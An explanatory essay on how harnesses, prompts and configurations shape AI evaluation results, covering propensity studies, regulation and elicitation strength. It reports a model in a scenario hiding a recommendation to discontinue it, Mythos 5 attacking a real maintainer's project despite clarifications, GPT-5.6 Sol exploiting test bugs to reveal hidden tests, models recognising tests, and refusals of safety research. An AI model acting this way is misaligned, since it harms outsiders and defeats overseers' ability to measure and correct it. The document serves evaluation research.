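Most of the assistant's character comes from the weights, because developers train models on conversations in which the assistant behaves in a certain way. The template prompts the model to write as that character, and the system prompt can add a job, a goal or a set of rules. Removing the template and system prompt does not reveal the model's own behavior, because the model would still continue the text, but perhaps as a different speaker.

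Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how much such additions matter. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes. In one, an AI assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They varied 12 features of the simulations independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal in the system prompt, telling it to avoid conduct that people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently or consult people.

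They modelled the probability of misconduct as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − … − *c*₁₂)),

where *b* is a baseline for one model in one scene and each *c* is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to about 50%. The researchers prefer these relative effects to absolute rates, partly because their first scenes typically produced no misconduct at all. They had to revise the scenes until some appeared, so the rates partly reflect their own persistence. To avoid favouring one explanation, they tried out each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

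This approach treats propensities as hidden properties that can be inferred from many observations, as a chemist infers solubility. A statement such as "a conflicting goal doubles this model's odds of misconduct" might hold across many scenes even if the rate of misconduct varies widely among them. But the equation assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. If a goal matters only when the model also has permission to act alone, the equation will average the goal's effect across scenes with and without that permission, for the reason Lewontin gave.

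A harness can also supply the character's memories. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI began most of its simulated scenarios with a compaction summary that the assessors had written, usually describing earlier failed attempts at a task. This avoids a long run and lets the assessors control what information the model starts with, but it also makes the invented history part of the configuration.

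### Safety scores in different harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four sets of questions covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, giving 60,112 graded responses. A simple ReAct loop and a harness in which several copies of the model worked together each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

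The third harness, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate run of the model and has a final run combine the results. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so most runs received an open question and the final run had to turn their answers into a choice.

Changing the question format had large effects even without map-reduce. In a comparison on matched questions, removing the answer options raised the score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so some of the increase may come from the change of grader. Gringras also found that grading by keywords typical of refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

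Gringras reports that the type of harness accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The harness's share can be small even when harnesses strongly affect individual models, because opposite effects can cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average gain of only one point. A developer choosing between the two models needs results from the harness it plans to use.

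### The replays of the Mythos 5 incident

Some of a model's behavior stays the same even when what it has been told changes a lot. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise for UK AISI when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but the model described the maintainer as simulated. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately runs such tests with internet access and some safety filters off. These conditions suit a test of ability, but they remove protections that would be in place in ordinary use.

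In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether better information would have stopped the model. They took the record of the run up to just before the model submitted the code and had the usual software summarise it. The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people, so they replaced these with neutral and accurate ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model resumed work from each version while a simulator generated fake results for its commands, so nothing reached the outside world.

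They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Twenty-five samples is a small number, but if the true rate were below about 89%, all 25 would continue the attack less than one time in 20.

Changing the facts had little effect on the model's behavior, but adding an explicit instruction had a large one. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. They still found this concerning, but noted that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary.

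The same weights also gave different results when the researchers asked a question instead of letting the task continue. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between answer and action. An assessor who studied a model's character by interviewing it could have missed the problem.

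Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. When different weights in nearly the same set-up behave so differently, much of the difference must come from the weights. There is a real propensity here to measure, but it does not come with a single rate:

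| Set-up | What counted | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replays from one point in the incident | Starting the attack | 83% |
| AISI's replays with 16 clarifications | Continuing or preparing the attack | 100% |
| The same, with an instruction not to attack | Continuing or preparing the attack | 12% |
| AISI's 100 new simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |

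Part of the spread comes from the different definitions in the middle column. But the second and third rows use the same definition, and they differ by 88 points because of one added section of text.

### When the model recognises a test

The text a model receives can contain signs that somebody is testing it, and the model's output can depend on those signs. If it does, the evaluation helps to cause the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

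OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it had a reason to. Apollo gave the model a context in which high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. It found such signs in none of the counterfactual samples used for comparison.

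The text that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform seems also to have revealed that it was being tested. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have done well because it recognised the test. The high scores slightly favour the first explanation, because they mean that nearly all the samples without visible suspicion were also correct. This evidence is limited because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

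Recognition also complicates AISI's larger evaluation, in which eight models worked through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Where it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
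| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of context in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
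| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Mostly cited practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers examined. The newer Claude models attacked much less but were also much more likely to suspect a test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

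Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its target is fake may attack when it would otherwise hold back. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. Assessors still can't simply discard such runs, because a model may also wrongly believe its target is fake in real use, as Mythos 5 did during the incident. OpenAI has found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. AISI's researchers therefore recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

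### What a claim about character needs

A zero in that table doesn't support a conclusion as broad as "Opus 5.5 doesn't attack outsiders". The evidence could support a claim that states the conduct, how the assessor recognised it, the range of configurations, and either a rate or an upper bound over that range. If the rate is an average, the claim must also give the weight of each configuration.

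When an assessor sees no misconduct in *n* independent runs, the upper bound on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For Opus 5.5's 300 runs, this bound is about 1%. But the runs are three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario largely determines whether the model attacks, there are effectively only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3%. The results therefore support the claim that Opus 5.5 tries to deliver malicious code in fewer than about 3% of cases in simulated scenarios like AISI's, with cyber filters off and reasoning effort at its maximum. This claim extends to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

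GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but the reasons it gave for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles. Its result may reflect a lack of ability more than a tendency not to attack, so a harness with better tools might raise the rate. Opus 4.8's 8% could also rise with compaction. AISI ran these scenarios without it, so most of that model's runs ended when its context window was full.

Refusals need to be counted separately, because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to misbehave in it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, but two of the models often refused to do the safety research they were given. Counting those refusals as runs without sabotage would make the bound look tighter than it is. AISI found fewer refusals in later models, but still warned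 that a limited set of scenarios cannot show that a model will never undermine safety research.

A model's worst failure rate across configurations is harder to bound than its average rate. If a search finds a configuration with a 20% failure rate, the worst rate is at least about that high, but a search that finds no failures shows little about untested configurations unless there is reason to think they resemble the tested ones. Even the average is hard to bound when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs, an assessor would need about three million runs without misbehavior, drawn from the configurations in which people will use the model.

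## What the choice commits an assessor to

Because the weights do not favour any one configuration, an assessor has to choose one for some other reason, and that reason limits what the score can show. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, from May 2026, matches three kinds of claim to three kinds of harness. The guidance gives an example of each:

| Claim | Suitable harness | Example |
|---|---|---|
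| The model can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | GPT-5.5 attacking simulated computer networks with compaction |
| Model A does better than model B under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance | METR's time horizons |
| The safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | AISI's custom harness for bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards |

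A run that suits one of these claims may not suit another. GPT-5.5 did better on the simulated networks when its harness used compaction. A harness without compaction could still compare several models under equal conditions, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do. OpenAI calls such avoidable understatement "a measurement failure" when the claim is about capability. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants the result reported as a lower bound.

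*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice, agreed by public bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends always grading different models' outputs in the same way. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the goal, since a model's results with a prompt that suits it badly show little about what it could do with a better one.

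### The imagined user or attacker

"Strong elicitation" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how strong. A claim that attackers cannot use a model to break into a network depends on assumptions about the attackers' skill, money and patience. OpenAI points out that if AISI had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards without its custom harness, the results might have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompts. It also warns that evaluators can exaggerate the danger by using more resources than any likely attacker would.

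A success rate alone does not show what an attacker can afford, so OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent, this is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

Suppose an attack costs $500 per attempt and works 2% of the time. A success then costs $25,000 on average, which many criminal groups could pay, although a 2% success rate may sound reassuring. This assumes that the attackers can recognise a success and that their failures do not alert the target.

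Developers' safety policies do not always describe the attacker in enough detail for such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of people who might misuse its model. The policy lists methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and teams of agents. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail about the resources it assumes these people have. Without that detail, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer has kept its promise.

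### Which mistake is worse

A weak set-up can miss a danger, while a strong one can overstate what ordinary users will get. How to balance these risks depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that attackers could really use the model to cause some harm, *M* the cost of missing that danger and *R* the cost of restricting the model needlessly. Restricting it has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

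*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as a needless restriction, the model should be restricted when *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Two people who agree that *p* is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to restrict the model, and they can't settle how bad each mistake is by testing the model further.

Deciding how to count cheating involves a similar choice between mistakes. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

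| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating had mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR disallowed the successes that came from cheating.

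Assessors decide how to count cheating when they grade, but how much cheating there is to count may depend on the harness. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. It believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. A prompt that discouraged cheating might therefore have brought the three figures closer together. METR gives no results with other prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

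METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the most serious level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the report, although METR says their review did not change any conclusions.

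### Credit for the developer's engineering

OpenAI built the compaction feature that helped GPT-5.5 on the simulated networks. An assessor who leaves compaction on treats it as part of what the test should measure, while one who turns it off treats it as outside help. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe the result as a comparison of systems when they give each model its own best set-up.

Whether the weights or the compaction software contributed more to a result matters for a ranking of models, but much less for a finding about danger, because a break-in does the same damage either way. To assess danger, the assessor needs to know who can obtain the software. If every customer can switch on compaction, a malicious customer can too, and a test without it covers only attackers who leave that advantage unused.

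Even an assessor who wants one harness for every model may have to make exceptions. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. The assessor has to judge whether such a change removes an unfair obstacle or gives a model special help.

### Keeping old scores comparable

A shared configuration also creates work later, because software and tests change. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its evaluations from Vivaria, software it had written itself, to Inspect, an open-source program from AISI. At the same time it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. To see what the change of software had done, it ran five models on the original tasks in both programs:

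| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 led o3 by 28 minutes in Vivaria and by 86 in Inspect. Much of that change may be noise, since the confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. But on the new set of tasks, each model scored about the same in both programs.

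The new tasks had a larger effect than the new software. With both changes, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If METR had used the new set-up only for new models, nobody could have separated the models' progress from the change in the test.

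METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the harness that handles tools. METR had run two other models on the new tasks in Vivaria but could not repeat those runs in Inspect because their developer had since withdrawn them.

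The statistics need upkeep too. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. METR could make this correction without new runs, but testing each new model requires them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may test some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

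### A worked example with a danger threshold

Suppose a laboratory has promised to withhold any model that completes at least 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. The model scores 45% in a minimal harness and 68% with strong elicitation (a better harness and a larger budget). Suppose also that the test is long enough that chance matters little, that the better harness contains no answers, and that the assessor developed it on separate tasks.

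| Result | What the assessor may write | What the assessor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, minimal harness | "In this harness, with this budget, the model completed 45% of the tasks." | "The model is below the danger threshold." |
| 68%, strong elicitation | "The model can complete at least 68% of these tasks for someone who has this harness and budget." | "Ordinary users can complete 68% of these tasks with the model." |

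Both permitted sentences are true, but the laboratory's promise is ambiguous because it specifies a score without a configuration. If the promise covers any set-up that a well-funded attacker could build, the 68% result means the laboratory must withhold the model. If it covers only the product the laboratory plans to sell, neither result is enough to decide, and the assessor has to test that product. The laboratory should choose between these readings before the test, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one that lets it release the model.

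If strong elicitation had produced 48%, the assessor could have written that no set-up tried had reached 50%. That claim is weaker than saying that no set-up could reach 50%, but it becomes more persuasive if the assessor describes the methods tried, the money spent and whether the score was still rising.

A laboratory that lacks the resources to run strong elicitation on every model might add a safety margin to the minimal-harness test. The gap between the two scores was 23 points, so the laboratory could treat a score of 27% in the minimal harness as a warning that a model may be able to reach 50%. This works only if the gap is about the same for the next model. If that model scored 25% in the minimal harness but gained 30 points from better elicitation, it would pass the test despite being able to reach 55%. The laboratory therefore has to repeat the strong elicitation from time to time,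 especially after changing how it trains its models.

### Hosted models and published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers controls part of every customer's configuration. It can add a system prompt, filter requests and replies, limit each customer's usage and close accounts. Customers still write their own prompts and harnesses, but within those controls. An assessor can therefore make a claim about how the model behaves while the controls stay in place. If someone finds a stronger harness, the company can test the model again and tighten the controls.

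Outsiders who test a hosted model depend on its owner for access. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. If an owner supplied only the filtered version, a low score might reflect the filters. The evaluator would then learn little about what would happen if someone bypassed the filters or stole the weights.

Anyone who downloads published weights can delete the system prompt, leave out the filters and write a new harness, and the developer cannot recall the copies. They can also train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing requests, which produces weights that the original test did not cover.

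For published weights, a single test can establish a lower bound. If the model completed 68% of the tasks, anyone with the same file, harness and budget should be able to get about the same result for as long as the file exists. A test cannot establish an upper bound on the model's future performance, because people may build better harnesses years later. It can support a limited negative claim, for example that a skilled team with $100,000 and the methods of 2026 failed to reach 50%, even after retraining the model. Such a claim is useful but becomes less relevant as methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

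Published weights make upkeep easier because researchers can retest them at any time, even if the developer has lost interest or closed. Researchers can also check the original result. Hosts can still serve the same model differently, so the International Network advises evaluators to record which host they used and to investigate any large difference from published scores.

### What official guidance requires

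The AI Act's distinction between models and systems resembles the distinction between weights and configuration. RTR, an Austrian regulator, explains that a general-purpose model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and applying that presumption requires no harness, prompt or score. But the developer must then evaluate the model, which requires choosing a configuration. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer.

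A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a harness uses no training compute, so on this criterion a company that greatly increased a model's abilities with a better harness would not become the model's provider. It could still have duties as the provider of an AI system.

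Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, applies to models, not systems, but developers following it must also consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Their evaluations must at least match both the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the harness and tools that users are expected to have.

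The Code allows for error in these tests. Developers must define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and add a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation. They must also report how they elicited the model's abilities, provide the system prompt and name the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes criteria that call for the system prompt of each of the developer's AI systems that uses the model. The developer may have to update the report if the model gains new tools or more computing power, or if people start using it in materially different ways.

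These provisions make "the model is acceptable" a conditional claim with a procedure for revising it. They do not prescribe a harness, so two developers could follow the Code and still produce scores that aren't comparable. The Code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but people who download published weights have no deadline. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

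American guidance is voluntary too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, announced a draft in January 2026 for anyone who tests language models or agents. The draft covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The International Network's guidance draws on it for three principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict, and the Network leaves evaluators to balance them according to their objective.

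The Network advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and to say whether safeguards were on. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the test questions to tune the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final score. The document does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the design of agent harnesses to other guidance.

### Whether a regulator can use conditional claims

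Even if the law requires a decision about a model, a regulator can base it on evidence that holds only under these conditions. Regulators in other fields routinely do this. A medicines agency, for example, approves a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, and does not need to know whether the drug is safe in every amount.

An AI regulator is likewise deciding about a particular release of a model. In the worked example, the score of 68% counts strongly against publishing the weights, because anyone could then build a similar harness. The score does not rule out a hosted service with filters, but the regulator would need a test of those filters against a capable attacker. The regulator might also allow access for a small group of security firms whose work requires the ability the test found. All three decisions concern the same weights, so calling the model dangerous would not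 help the regulator choose between them.

The objection is stronger when the conditions are too narrow. A regulator can do little with a model's 45% score in a harness that no attacker would use. A useful claim has to cover the set-ups that people are likely to use, and somebody has to watch for changes that would make it out of date. With a hosted model, the regulator can make the company responsible for watching and require new tests or tighter controls. Once weights are published, new tests can still warn people who might be harmed, but nobody can reverse the release. The regulator therefore has to decide before the release, using a forecast of what other people will be able to build.
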